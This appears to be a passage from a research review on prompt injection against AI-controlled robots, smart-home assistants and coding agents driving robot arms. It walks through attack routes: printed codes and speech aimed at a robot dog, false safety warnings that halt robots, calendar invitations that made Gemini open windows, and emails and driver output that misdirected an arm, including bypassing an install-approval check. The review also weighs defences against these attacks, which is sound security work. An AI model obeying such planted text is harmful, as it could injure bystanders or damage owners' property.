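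This method outperformed earlier attacks by up to 89.3% in changing the plan and up to 43.7% in changing the outcome, though these figures are not success rates. Liu and colleagues assume that the attacker can already alter the description, a much stronger assumption than that the attacker can put up a sign. Their work is better evidence of what a false description can cause than of how easily an outsider could create one.

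In tests on three simulated platforms, Liu and colleagues also found that attacks altered robots' plans clearly more often than they led to completed actions. A plan fails if the object it names does not exist, is out of reach or cannot be used in the way the plan requires. In the kitchen experiments, however, the robots completed on average nearly all the harmful steps that the model attempted. The two findings are compatible, since an attacker who wants any damage at all has an easier task than one who wants a particular outcome. Breaking a nearby object is simple, whereas Liu and colleagues needed a specific false belief to lead to a specific result. The kitchen system also had no safety filter.

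### The robot dog at Black Hat

In August 2026, a security team called BT6 demonstrated attacks on a Unitree Go2, a commercial four-legged robot, at the Black Hat conference in the United States. The robot used two versions of Google's Gemini Robotics-ER model, according to a Russian trade-press report, *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека* (Antipov, 2026). The team attacked through the robot's built-in camera and microphone, without stealing a password or changing the robot's software.

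In one demonstration, the robot's camera read a printed code containing an instruction aimed at a person nearby. This was indirect prompt injection, because the instruction came from an object and not from the operator. The tests with sound are harder to classify. Phrases spoken near the robot became part of the model's context and could make its behaviour more aggressive. The injection was indirect if the microphone is there to pick up the surroundings, but direct if the robot is meant to take spoken orders from whoever is present, because the speaker was then using the normal command channel. The robot's failure to check who was speaking is a problem in both cases.

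According to the headline of Antipov's report, the robot attacked a person, but the article describes only a noticeable change in behaviour after the robot read the code. The demonstration shows that a commercially available robot running a recent model can respond to planted instructions. The article gives no number of trials or success rate, so it is unclear how reliably the robot responds to them.

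BT6 also described cases in which earlier input made the robot ignore, delay or reinterpret later commands. This could be more serious than a single wrong movement, because an operator who notices the problem might be unable to correct it with a new command. A stop button that bypasses the language model would avoid this. Steinberg and Gal (2026) found in *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* that spoken false safety alerts can also halt a robot that should keep working.

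Another demonstration, at the CyberSec 2026 conference in Taiwan, used a robot dog with a vision-language-action model, which goes from image to movement without writing a plan in between. iThome's *【臺灣資安大會直擊】當Physical AI走進現實，一張傳單就可讓機器人出拳攻擊* reports that the dog normally made a heart gesture when it saw a picture of a smiling woman. When a researcher held a flyer with hostile words in front of the picture, the dog raised its fists.

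If the words caused this, the weakness does not depend on a written plan. But the flyer also covered part of the picture, and the account mentions no test with harmless text on the flyer, so the change in the image alone could have caused it. VicOne, which staged the demonstration and trained the robot, sells security for robots and vehicles. Choosing a gesture from a small trained set is also very different from deciding to hit someone.

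### What carries over to products?

Some commercial robots let a language model choose their movements. Penn Engineering's *It's Surprisingly Easy to Jailbreak LLM-Driven Robots* names Boston Dynamics' robot dog Spot, Figure's humanoids and Unitree's Go2 as early examples linked to ChatGPT. A planted sign's effect on such a robot would depend on which actions the model can select.

Boston Dynamics' *Tools for Your To Do List with Spot and Gemini Robotics* describes giving the model a short list of actions: moving between locations, taking pictures, and identifying, grasping and putting down objects. As long as the software enforces that list, no text can add another kind of action to it. Text could still mislead the model into making Spot pick up the wrong object or carry it to the wrong place.

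Unitree's robots appear to have weaker limits. Antipov reports that BT6 found a function in the Go2's software that switches off obstacle avoidance, and concluded that giving the AI conflicting roles could disable object detection. A safeguard meant to contain a language model's mistakes adds little protection against planted text if the model can turn it off. In *Skynet Starter Kit*, a talk at the Chaos Communication Congress, Qu, Xu and Xiao describe using prompt injection against the built-in AI agent in Unitree's humanoid robots to gain full control of the robot's computer. The attacker addressed the robot directly, so this doesn't show that a sign would achieve the same, but it does show that a misled model can cause damage beyond a badly chosen movement.

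The evidence is weaker still for cars. DriveLM is a research system, and Burbano and colleagues ran it with general-purpose models not specifically trained to drive. They expect that such training alone would not remove the weakness, but they did not test this. A car whose language model only advises a conventional planner would also be less exposed than one whose language model picks the manoeuvre. The success rates in the driving task therefore can't be applied to cars on sale, just as the early stop-sign results couldn't be.

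For planted text to cause harm, several things have to go wrong in turn:

*P*(harm) = *P*(read) × *P*(obeyed, if read) × *P*(feasible, if obeyed) × *P*(not stopped, if feasible)

In an invented example, a robot reads a planted notice half the time, the model follows 80% of the notices it reads, half of the resulting plans are feasible, and other safeguards miss one in ten of those. The chance of harm is 2% per encounter, but a paper that measured only whether the model followed the notice might report an attack success rate of 80%. CHAI mostly measured whether the model followed the text. The kitchen experiments skipped the reading step by inserting the text directly, and had no safeguards that could stop the robot. None of these studies measured all four probabilities on one commercial machine.

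The last probability also varies with the attacker's aim. A separate brake with its own distance sensor could have stopped the small car in the corridor, whatever the language model decided. It would not stop a drone from following the wrong car, or a delivery robot from carrying medicines to the wrong door, because both machines would be moving normally.

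## Why is a false safety warning hard for a robot to ignore?

A robot should stop when someone shouts that a person is in danger, so anyone who can fake such a warning can stop the robot. Steinberg and Gal call this semantic denial of service. It requires only a few plausible words, while an ordinary denial-of-service attack floods a computer with traffic until it cannot respond.

A false warning doesn't have to overcome a model's safety training, as a jailbreak does, because stopping is the intended response. Steinberg and Gal tested this on a version of the open model Qwen3-VL with most of its safety training removed. That version stopped for 14.5% of false warnings, compared with 13.8% for the ordinary version. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) describes a similar, earlier weakness in chatbots, where attackers falsely trigger the safety filter so that it blocks legitimate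 users.

Strangers have no authority to redirect a robot, but owners want their robots to stop when anyone tells them to, including a visitor or a child. A robot therefore shouldn't ignore an order to stop just because the speaker lacks authority.

### When is it right to stop?

Let *p* be the chance that a warning is real, *H* the cost of the harm if the robot ignores a real warning, and *S* the cost of stopping for a false one. The robot should stop if:

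*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *S*

A robot should stop for a warning when *p* > *S* ÷ (*H* + *S*), where *p* is the probability that the warning is true, *H* is the harm from an injury and *S* is the harm from a needless stop. Suppose *H* is 1,000,000 and *S* is 100. The robot should then stop whenever *p* exceeds about 0.0001, or one in 10,000. If 999 warnings in 1,000 are false, *p* is 0.001. Ignoring a warning causes an average harm of 1,000 and stopping causes about 100, so the robot should still stop.

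The rule also shows how much disruption an attacker can cause. With these costs, the owner should accept up to 10,000 false stops for each real danger, at a total cost of 1,000,000. Each stop would be the right decision, but together they could close a warehouse. If false warnings became more common than that, the robot should ignore all warnings, including the real one.

Railways already face this problem. On 5 April 2026, the control centre of Taiwan's high-speed railway received a false alarm by radio and told four trains to stop, "in accordance with procedure" (Taipei Times, 2026). The trains were 48 minutes late. According to the operator's statement in an earlier Taipei Times (2026) article, the alarm appeared to come from a maintenance radio, and staff questioned the sender only after the trains had stopped. Prosecutors later charged a university student (Focus Taiwan, *Student indicted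 over false alarm that halted high-speed rail trains*, 2026). In Poland, unauthorised radio signals stopped 25 trains in one day in August 2023 (Reuters, 2023).

Under the stopping rule, the Taiwanese controllers were right to stop the trains first and check afterwards. It may be equally sensible for a language model to halt a robot in response to a shout.

### False warnings in simulated homes

Steinberg and Gal had four vision-language models choose actions for a simulated household robot. For each decision, a model received a computer-generated picture of a room, a task such as fetching something from a counter, and a transcript of what the robot's microphone had picked up. It then chose one of 25 actions. In the attack trials, the transcript included one of 15 short false warnings in English or Chinese.

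The hard-stop rate is the share of trials in which the model chose to stop. Steinberg and Gal also report a disruption success rate, which adds trials in which the model called a person needlessly or only acknowledged the warning instead of continuing the task.

Without a warning, undefended models stopped in fewer than 0.5% of trials. Across all 15 warnings, they stopped in 9.6% to 40.4% of trials, depending on the model. The table shows only the five most effective warnings, first with no defence and then with a standing instruction to distrust everything the microphone picked up.

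| Model | Hard stops, no defence | Any disruption, no defence | Hard stops, told to distrust audio | Any disruption, told to distrust audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 71.0% | 77.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5-Nano | 70.4% | 70.4% | 1.7% | 26.7% |
| InternVL3.5 | 45.0% | 45.0% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-VL | 84.0% | 96.0% | 10.0% | 98.0% |

Steinberg and Gal claim that defences change the form of the disruption without ending it, and Qwen's last two figures are the main evidence for this. When Qwen was told to distrust audio, it rarely stopped, but in 88% of trials it acknowledged the warning or called someone instead of continuing its task.

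The 98% overstates the attack's effect, however, because Qwen often did this without a warning. Steinberg and Gal attribute 31.5 percentage points to the attack, which implies a baseline of 66.5%, but elsewhere they give a range of 9.8% to 59.8% for Qwen without an attack. The baselines they report for other models are lower, at under 4% for InternVL and 4% to 18% for Gemini.

Steinberg and Gal also compared three ways of routing speech to the model. In the first, the operator's commands and all other speech shared a single transcript. In the second, software labelled the operator's speech as verified and other speech as unknown. In the third, the operator typed commands and only background speech came through the microphone. Across all warnings and instructions, typed commands gave the lowest hard-stop rates, 2.2% to 3.9%, compared with 4.9% to 14.0% when commands were spoken. Labels cut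 InternVL's rate from 11.8% to 4.9% but slightly raised those of Gemini and Qwen.

The result for typed commands is hard to interpret because the paper elsewhere describes the false warning itself as arriving in the operator's typed message. If that is correct, the low rates are weak evidence that separating the operator from background speech helps.

The models didn't get used to false warnings either. In four-turn conversations, the undefended models stopped on 24.2% to 87.0% of the turns that contained a false warning. These rates are for single decisions, so they don't show how long a robot would stand still or how soon it would go back to work.

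### Why some warnings were more convincing

Two different warnings stopped the models more often than the same warning given twice. Qwen stopped in 70.0% of trials after one warning, 45.8% after a repeated one and 90.0% after two different ones. For GPT-5-Nano, the figures were 64.6%, 69.4% and 96.7%. Gemini stopped about as often after two different warnings (77.5%) as after a repeated one (75.0%), but stopped in 98.3% of trials after three different ones. Steinberg and Gal's summary describes two different warnings as two to eight times as effective as a repeat, but the ratio in these results is never more than about two.

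Their explanation is that the models treat different warnings as independent evidence. That would be sound reasoning if the warnings really were independent:

odds of danger afterwards = odds before × *L*₁ × *L*₂

Suppose the chance of danger starts at one in 1,000, and each warning is 20 times more likely when there is danger than when there is none. One warning raises the chance of danger to about 2%, and two independent warnings raise it to about 29%. If both warnings come from the same loudspeaker, the second adds almost nothing, but a transcript of the warnings doesn't show that they share a source.

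The models' written reasoning gives this explanation some support, since it referred to at least two kinds of signal in 63.0% of stops after different warnings and 46.1% after repeated ones. Pairing a stop order with a reported hazard also worked slightly better than pairing two stop orders (31.3% against 28.0%), but a difference that small is weak evidence. Steinberg and Gal present the explanation as a hypothesis.

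When all speech shared one transcript, false warnings of hazards that would have been visible to the camera stopped the robot in only 1.5% to 5.8% of trials, averaged across models and instructions. A false warning of a fault inside the robot, which the camera could not see, stopped the robot in 15.7%. The model had no temperature reading or other internal data to check that warning against.

Whether a camera can see the hazard doesn't fully explain the results. A warning about another hazard that a camera cannot see caused hard stops in only 5.0% of trials, but its disruption rate of 59.0% was the highest of all 15 warnings. The models usually alerted someone or acknowledged the warning, which may be a better response to that hazard than standing still.

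### Why the defences also suppressed real warnings

Steinberg and Gal tested seven standing instructions for the model. One was a baseline with no defence, and the other six were instructions to distrust all audio, obey only registered voices, wait for several consistent warnings, check the camera, slow down instead of stopping, or reason through a list of checks.

A model that works only from a transcript and a picture cannot tell a real warning from a false one when the words and the scene are the same. Any instruction that makes it ignore the false warning will therefore make it ignore the real one equally often. The model can respond differently only if it also receives something that differs between the two, such as a reading from another sensor.

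Steinberg and Gal say that every defence that reduced false stops also suppressed responses to real hazards, but they give detailed figures only for the instruction to distrust audio. With that instruction, all four models responded to fewer than 7% of genuine hazards, and GPT-5-Nano responded to 0.6%. Steinberg and Gal don't report how often the undefended models responded in the same test, so the size of the drop is unclear.

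Some defences made the problem worse. Telling InternVL to check the camera raised its hard-stop rate from 45% to 71%. Telling Qwen to obey only registered voices raised its rate from 84% to 94%, perhaps because a model cannot recognise a voice from a transcript.

The disruption rate understates how well the instruction to slow down and alert the operator works. The instruction cut Gemini's hard stops from 71% to 12% but left disruption at 53%, because an alert counts as disruption. If the warning might be real, asking a person is often the right thing to do. But operators who get too many false alerts may stop responding, as airline crews do with false terrain warnings.

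### Would a separate alarm channel help?

Steinberg and Gal conclude that developers should change the robot's architecture instead of its prompt. They say the robot should treat sound as untrusted and should not rely on the language model alone to decide whether a spoken warning is real. They suggest verifying voices before transcription, using hardware interlocks, and running a hazard detector outside the language model. Their experiments show that prompts are a poor defence, but they did not test any of these alternatives.

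A physical stop button is the simplest separate channel. Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop Procedures* describes one on the back of a legged robot. An attacker would have to walk up to each robot and press its button in view of anyone nearby, whereas a false announcement could stop every robot in earshot. Steinberg and Gal acknowledge that someone with physical access could also unplug a robot or block its path. But the button may be out of reach for a person trapped under the robot's arm, and a bystander across the room may only have time to shout.

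Attackers can also get into a separate alarm channel. The Taiwanese railway had a dedicated alarm system, but a legislator said the student got past seven layers of verification. The operator has since added encrypted identity checks and a way to detect radios that register from an unexpected place, according to 三立新聞網's *男大生駭無線電害高鐵急停 鐵道局調查結果「抓出3缺失」高鐵：已改善*. These measures suit a railway whose staff carry registered radios, but a robot in a shop cannot issue credentials to every customer who might need to warn it about a child behind it.

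*AuthGuard-R* proposes labelling each piece of information by source. Speech and text on signs could inform the robot's planner but could not change the authorised destination or task. This works well against an order to deliver a parcel elsewhere, but less well against a false warning. If the warning stalls the planner, a gate that rejects unauthorised actions cannot make the planner propose a useful one. *AuthGuard-R* also points out that a signed mission may be unsafe, so a bystander may have good reason to interrupt it.

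An independent sensor lets a robot check a bystander's warning before deciding whether to make a full stop. In the earlier example, 999 in 1,000 warnings are false. Suppose a sensor misses 1% of real hazards and correctly clears 99% of false warnings. After an all-clear, the chance of danger drops to about one in 100,000, well below the one-in-10,000 threshold, so the robot can carry on. This works only if the sensor can detect the kind of danger reported. The robot could therefore respond to a stranger's shout with a short pause and a check, then stop for longer if the sensor detects a hazard or the result is unclear. An attacker could still cause many pauses, but each would be less disruptive than a full stop.

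### When stopping is itself dangerous

Under the stopping rule, the chance of danger must be higher to justify stopping when a needless stop can hurt someone. If *S* is 50,000 instead of 100, the robot should stop only when the chance of danger exceeds about 4.8%. A warning with a one-in-1,000 chance of being real would then justify slowing down or looking again, but not stopping in fast traffic.

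More than 100 of Baidu's driverless taxis stopped in Wuhan, China, on the evening of 31 March 2026. Newsday reported that some passengers were afraid to get out because their car was in the middle lane of a ring road with traffic on both sides. The Star's *Robotaxi outage caused by ‘system failure’* (2026) cited local media reports that some passengers were trapped for nearly two hours. Police blamed a system malfunction and reported no injuries. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) later reported that the cars had stopped where they were as a "minimal risk" response to losing their connection to Baidu's cloud service, and that several rear-end collisions followed.

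A false warning that triggered the same response as in Wuhan could have had the same result, though nobody faked a warning there. According to 凤凰网, a draft of China's mandatory standard for automated driving required vehicles to handle a lost connection sensibly on their own. TechNode's *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public* (2026) reports that the final standard takes effect on 1 July 2027.

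Aircraft have even fewer safe ways to stop. A fixed-wing drone must keep moving to stay up, and a hovering drone drains its battery, so a sensible response to a warning might be to climb, circle or land at a known site. Walking robots have a similar problem. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* explains that cutting power to a humanoid's motors makes it fall, which may be worse than the hazard that prompted the stop. ISO, the international standards body, has a committee draft of a safety standard for self-balancing industrial robots.

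Even a fixed robot arm can cause harm by stopping unsafely. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, tested ways to make simulated robot arms abandon a forbidden task partway through. One existing method cut task completion from 99.7% to 11.7%, but the arm dropped an object or caused another physical incident in 27.5% of runs, up from 12.1%. When the researchers trained the arm to hold still and keep its grip, completion fell to 1.3% with no recorded incidents. They used this method only on tasks where a preliminary test had shown that holding still was safe.

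## Can an email or a web page cause a physical action?

An email can cause a physical action only through an AI agent that both reads outside text and operates a device. The sender can be anywhere, whereas someone who shouts a false warning has to be within earshot of the robot. Researchers have used a calendar invitation to open the windows of a real home through such an agent, and an email to misdirect an agent that controls a simulated robot arm. Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which a public web page moved a machine, though some robot planners can now search the web while they work.

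### The links between a message and a movement

A planted delivery note can send the delivery robot to the wrong house only if several things happen in sequence. The pharmacist gives the robot a harmless task, the planner opens the note to find the right floor, the language model treats the stranger's instruction in the note as part of the task, and the navigation software takes the robot to the new address.

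The same links appear in the two main experiments on such attacks.

| Link | Smart-home experiment | Robot-arm experiment |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider can put text where the agent will read it | Calendar invitation | Email, update notes or driver output |
| A harmless task makes the agent read it | The user asks about upcoming events | The user's task requires the agent to read the content |
| The model acts on the text | It takes the text as a command | It follows an instruction or accepts a false statement |
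| The agent has a tool that controls a device | Smart-home controls | The arm's controls and settings file |
| Nothing blocks the action | No effective safeguard at the time | The agent never asked for confirmation |
| The device can do it | The windows had motors | The arm sometimes failed |

If any link is missing, the attack fails. For example, an assistant that reads email but controls no devices cannot open a window, though it might leak private messages. The first link is usually the easiest for an attacker because sending an email costs almost nothing and the attacker can try again. Developers add the fourth link on purpose because an assistant that can operate devices is more useful.

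### A calendar invitation that opened windows

In *Invitation Is All You Need*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) attacked three assistants based on Google's Gemini models: the web app, the mobile app and Google Assistant. In these assistants, a central language model called the orchestrator plans the work and hands parts of it to specialised agents. One handles the calendar, another email, and a third operates lights, heating and other appliances through Google Home.

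Google had already partly separated these agents, so that only the orchestrator could start an agent and each agent passed back only its output. But the calendar agent's output includes event titles, and whoever sends an invitation writes its title. The researchers sent their own accounts invitations with planted text in the titles. When the user asked about upcoming events, the titles went to the orchestrator, which treated the planted text as a command. It acted only after the user's next reply, so the windows opened after an ordinary remark that had nothing to do with them.

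The paper describes 14 attack scenarios in five classes.

| Class | What happens | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term context poisoning | Planted text changes the current conversation | Offensive speech, spam, phishing |
| Long-term memory poisoning | The assistant stores the text for later conversations | Disinformation |
| Tool misuse | The agent that read the text misuses its own tools | Deleting or adding calendar events |
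| Automatic agent invocation | The text sets off a different agent | Opening windows, switching on a boiler, controlling lights |
| Automatic app invocation | The text opens another app on the phone | Downloading a file, locating the user, starting a video call, leaking meetings, leaking emails, a self-spreading attack |

Only three of the 14 scenarios affected the home itself, and all three used calendar invitations. The researchers used emails to start a video call and leak data, but not to operate an appliance. The paper says it demonstrates all 14 scenarios, but it takes the disinformation scenario from earlier work and presents phishing and the self-spreading attack as further uses of techniques it had already demonstrated.

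These demonstrations prove that the attacks were possible, but the paper doesn't report the number of attempts or the success rate. The attacks also depended on the victim's Google Calendar settings. The calendar can add invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after the user responds. Nassi and colleagues expect that most people keep the default setting. A stricter setting would block many strangers, but not necessarily a colleague or former partner who is already a known sender.

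### How likely is "very likely"?

Nassi and colleagues rated the risk of each scenario by adapting a standard for car cybersecurity. They scored six factors from 0 to 3, with 3 being the easiest for an attacker, and took the average:

likelihood = (equipment + expertise + opportunity + knowledge + preparation time + user interaction) ÷ 6

For most scenarios, the description gives a score of (3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) ÷ 6 = 2.5, and any score of 2.4 or higher counts as "very likely". The score measures how easy an attack is, not how often anyone attempts it, so a scenario can be "very likely" even if it has never happened outside a test.

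The researchers then combined likelihood with impact and rated the window attack as critical. That rating depends on the privacy impact, because someone could photograph a resident through the open window. They rated the safety impact, including the chance of a burglary, one level lower. They rated the attacks on the boiler and the lights as high risks. The paper reports that 73% of the threats were high to critical, but its list puts ten of 14 threats in that range, which is 71%.

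### Google's fixes and a second attack

Nassi and colleagues reported their findings to Google on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to develop fixes. The team presented the work at the Black Hat conference that August. By then Google said it had fixed the specific flaws, according to Android Authority's *Poisoned calendar invite shows just how easily Gemini can be tricked* (2025).

Google's statement in the paper describes three main changes. Gemini now asks users to approve sensitive operations, including device control, uses a classifier to filter out malicious instructions, and removes suspicious links. Google reran the original attacks and many variations to check the fixes, but the statement includes no success rates. Google also lists training on adversarial examples and security notices for users among Gemini's defences.

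Or Yair, one of the three researchers, soon got around these defences using message notifications that Gemini reads on Android phones. Paganini (2026) reports in *Fake Context Alignment* that the new attack could again control smart-home devices. Yair's company, SafeBreach, told Google about the attack in August 2025, and Google patched it in mid-November by improving its classifiers, according to SecurityWeek. SafeBreach published the details in June 2026. The Hacker News (2026) reports no evidence that anyone used the technique outside research.

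The second attack helps test the first paper's predictions. Nassi and colleagues had estimated that a combination of five defences would reduce the likelihood score to (1 + 1 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 2) ÷ 6, or about 1.17, just below the boundary of 1.2 between "unlikely" and "moderately likely". One more point on any factor would raise the score above 1.2 and make the window attack a high risk instead of a medium one.

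Paganini reports that Yair spent months on the second attack, which fits the prediction that better defences would make attacks slow to prepare. The attack still succeeded, so Google's first round of fixes, including user confirmation, was not enough to protect home devices. Its success doesn't show that the researchers' estimate was wrong, because Google had not adopted exactly the five defences they proposed.

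HKU's *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* describes how another attack on Gemini revealed private meeting data and created deceptive calendar events. Google has patched both of the published routes to home devices, but strangers can still put text in calendar entries and messages that Gemini reads.

The possible harm also depends on which devices an assistant can operate. In November 2024, Willison (2024) quoted Google's guidance that Gemini could control lights, heating, window coverings and appliances such as washers and vacuums, but could not perform some actions on locks, doors, gates, garage doors and cameras. The guidance also warned users not to rely on Gemini where someone could be injured if a device failed to start or stop. An open window can let in a burglar much as an unlocked door can, so limits based on device type may omit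 some devices that matter for security.

### Coding agents that control a robot arm

A smart-home assistant can only use the controls its developers have connected. A coding agent is less limited, because it can write a new program for each task. In Sun and Zhang's robot-arm study (November 2026), the agent looked at the scene through a camera, then wrote and ran code to move the arm. The models had no special training for the robot.

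Sun and Zhang's benchmark, ArmedAgent, has 36 simulated tasks in five settings, including an office and a laboratory. In 17 of them a harmless request becomes dangerous because of something in the scene, and in eight the user asks for something harmful. Only the remaining 11 tasks test indirect prompt injection. Sun and Zhang tested three of OpenAI's GPT-6-series models in its Codex coding agent, and ran one of the models at three levels of reasoning effort. They published percentages, which correspond to these counts:

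| Model | Successful injections | Unsafe outcomes across all tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra, low effort | 10 of 11 | 26 of 36 |
| GPT-6-Astra, medium effort | 9 of 11 | 27 of 36 |
| GPT-6-Astra, high effort | 10 of 11 | 33 of 35 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 9 of 11 | 32 of 35 |
| GPT-6.1-Terra | 9 of 11 | 28 of 35 |

The last three rows are consistent with a total of 35 tasks, so they probably exclude one task in which the user asked for something harmful.

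Sun and Zhang conclude that more capable agents are more likely to complete harmful tasks. Their overall results for GPT-6-Astra support this, since its rate of unsafe outcomes rose from 72% at low effort to 94% at high effort. The injection results do not show the same pattern, because the number of successes went from ten to nine and back to ten, and the three models also differed by only one task.

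Eleven tasks are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. If they were a random sample of possible attacks, nine successes would be consistent with a true rate between about 48% and 98%. Sun and Zhang wrote the tasks by hand, so even that range may not apply to other emails and robots.

No model refused a task or asked for confirmation in any of the tests. This is worrying, but the scoring had no clear category for an agent that ignored the planted text and finished the user's task. Sun and Zhang sorted each run into a successful attack, a refusal or a failed attempt. One or two of the unsuccessful injections in each row could therefore be cases where the model correctly ignored the planted text without mentioning it.

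The kind of task may partly explain the high success rates. Each of Sun and Zhang's injection tasks required the agent to read the content where the text was planted. If a user asks an agent to deal with an email, following a plausible request in it can look like part of the task.

### Emails, drivers and updates

Sun and Zhang tested an email that gave an agent a false joint limit for a robot arm. They counted the attack as a success once the agent had saved the new limit, even if the arm had not moved. The lower limit reduced how far the arm could reach, so the harm was a loss of availability, not a dangerous movement.

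In another task, an email led the robot arm to press a key on a computer, which approved the installation of malicious software. Coding agents often have to ask a person before they install a program, but the arm's key press bypassed that check.

Agents that control robots also read text that ordinary office agents don't. One source is the driver, the software that sends commands to the robot arm and reports its position. Coding agents read the driver's output to find out what the arm is doing. An attacker who supplies a false driver can plant text in that output, where it may look like a reading from the machine. An attacker can also plant text in the notes that come with a forged software update.

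A malicious driver is a more serious breach than a malicious email because the robot's owner must first install it. Once installed, it might be able to misdirect the arm without involving a language model. An attacker needs less access to exploit update notes if the agent reads them before anyone installs the update. Sun and Zhang do not give separate success rates for emails, drivers and updates, so their results cannot show which is most dangerous. They also do not report how many successful injections made the arm move.

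All five trials on a real robot arm ended in the harmful outcome, which shows that the agent can cause damage with real hardware. But none of these trials involved planted text, so the evidence that an email can make the agent cause damage comes only from simulation.

### Planted instructions already on the web

An attacker who plants instructions in a web page, rather than an email, usually does not choose who reads them. To measure how common such instructions are, Khodayari, Acharya and two colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses, mostly from October 2025, for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of prompt injection (*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, 2026). They then checked the matches, because many came from articles and tutorials about prompt injection.

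This search confirmed 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Two other databases of internet-connected servers brought the total to 15,387 instructions on 11,722 pages. About 87% were invisible to human visitors. Most came from website operators, and 1.4% came from users, for example in comments.

Many of these instructions were meant to keep AI systems away rather than take control of them. The researchers could assign an instruction more than one aim, so the counts below add up to more than the total.

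| Aim | Instructions |
|---|---|
| Disrupt an AI system or spoil its output | 8,894 |
| Protect personal data or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Reveal whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 |
| Override earlier instructions for no clear purpose | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Extract secrets | 13 |

The instructions targeted data scrapers, search engines, customer-support systems, hiring software and agents that carry out tasks online. None of these categories covers robots, vehicles or building controls. The researchers developed the categories from the instructions they found, so a large group of instructions aimed at physical machines would probably have stood out. A few could still be hidden in the broad categories. The search would also have missed unfamiliar wording, many instructions in other languages, text inside images and pages that show planted text only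 to certain agents.

Most of the planted instructions had little effect on current models. In 5,200 test runs, the researchers gave 13 models web pages to summarise and checked whether they followed the planted text. Small models followed it in 8% of runs when they received the page as plain text. Closed-source models, including GPT models, followed it in 0.6% of runs across all formats.

Across all 13 models, the success rate was 3.9% for plain text and 1.1% for pages that kept their HTML code. Khodayari and Acharya suggest that the code helps models recognise hidden text. A robot planner that receives only the words from a search result would not have that clue. However, the rate for HTML was lower partly because some pages were too long for the models to process.

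A summary also gives a model little opportunity to cause physical harm. The study measured changes in the models' written answers and did not test whether an agent would then use a tool. The low rates apply to crude instructions aimed at other systems, and rates could be much higher for text written for a particular robot. Sun and Zhang's results show how effective text written for a specific task can be.

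The number of malicious instructions may be growing, as Google found 32% more of them in February 2026 than in November 2025, according to SecurityWeek. Google saw few advanced attacks, however, and said most of its early matches were harmless. Its scan excluded social media. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that neither Google nor the security company Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Forcepoint did find the same templates on several websites, which suggests that some attackers share tools.

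### Which machines can read the web and move?

Robot planners with web access are already available. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a Google model that watches video, talks to people and plans multi-step tasks. It can call Google Search or any other function the developer provides. Google made it publicly available to developers in July 2026 and demonstrated it with Boston Dynamics' robot dog Spot, which fetched a snack. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, from the previous generation, could also call Google Search (Google DeepMind, 2025).

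These planners usually send instructions to a vision-language-action model, which turns them into movements of the robot's joints. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced Google's newest vision-language-action model in November 2026. If planted text on a web page altered the plan, the vision-language-action model would receive an ordinary instruction, such as to pick up a cup, and could not detect that a stranger had caused it.

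| System | Outside text it can read | What it can control | Published evidence of planted text working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini assistant with Google Home | Emails, invitations, messages and web content | Home appliances | Invitations opened windows and switched on a boiler and lights, before Google's fixes |
| Coding agent with a robot arm | Emails, files, web pages and driver output | The arm and its settings | 9 or 10 of 11 simulated tasks |
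| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | Search results, speech and text in view | Any robot or function a developer connects | Earlier demonstration on a robot dog with a related model and a printed code, not a web page |

Hansen and Xu report that Gemini Robotics ER 2 is better than its predecessor at following safety instructions and detecting people nearby. It stopped a humanoid robot when someone came close. Those tests do not show whether the model would follow an instruction hidden in a search result. Developers choose which functions to connect to the model, so two robots that use it could face very different risks.

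There is less evidence about cars. Nassi and colleagues expect language models to become part of autonomous vehicles and warn that hijacking a moving car could threaten lives, but they did not test this on a car. The danger would depend on what the car's assistant could control. Planted text could change the cabin temperature, which would be a nuisance, or send passengers to the wrong destination. It could interfere with steering or braking only if the assistant had some control over them.

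A web page could also mislead a robot without giving it any instructions. Google DeepMind's example for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 was a robot that sorts objects by rules it looks up. If the page gave the wrong rule, the robot could put an object in the wrong place while doing what its owner had asked. Misplaced waste paper would hardly matter, but a battery in the wrong bin could start a fire.

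## Can AI agents be built to read outside text without obeying it?

A delivery robot has to read the customer's email to find the right gate, so its developers can't cut it off from outside text. They have to make it use the facts in an email but ignore any orders. They can mark outside text as data, train the model to rank instructions by source, look for suspicious content before the model reads it, or design the system so that the component that reads the email cannot choose what the robot does. Marking, training and detection all depend on a model judging text correctly. Separating reading from acting can protect the robot even when the model is fooled, but it stops the robot from doing some useful work.

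### Marking outside text as data

An agent's software can put an email between markers before passing it to the language model, and tell the model to treat everything inside the markers as information. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions. Spotlighting marks or encodes outside text to make its origin more obvious to the model, and sandwich prompting repeats the user's task after the outside text.

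Marking adds only a few words to each request, needs no retraining and hardly limits what the agent can do. David C cites Microsoft research in which marking made injection harder. The HTML code in Khodayari and Acharya's test pages may have helped in the same way. But marking relies on the model following the markers, and nothing forces it to. In experiments by Ye and colleagues, a passage's style could affect the model more than its label did.

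The software also has to identify where the outside text begins and ends. An email program can do this, but a robot's camera captures the words on a sign in the same image as the pavement. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey, lists masking text in images as a proposed defence. Masking all text would protect a robot from planted notices, but it would also hide useful ones, such as the notice about the side door.

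### Training models to rank instructions

Developers can also train a model to give some sources priority over others. The training examples contain conflicting instructions. For example, a user asks for a summary of a document that contains an order, and training rewards the model for following the user. OpenAI researchers described this approach in 2024 as an instruction hierarchy, with the developer's instructions at the top and text from tools and documents at the bottom.

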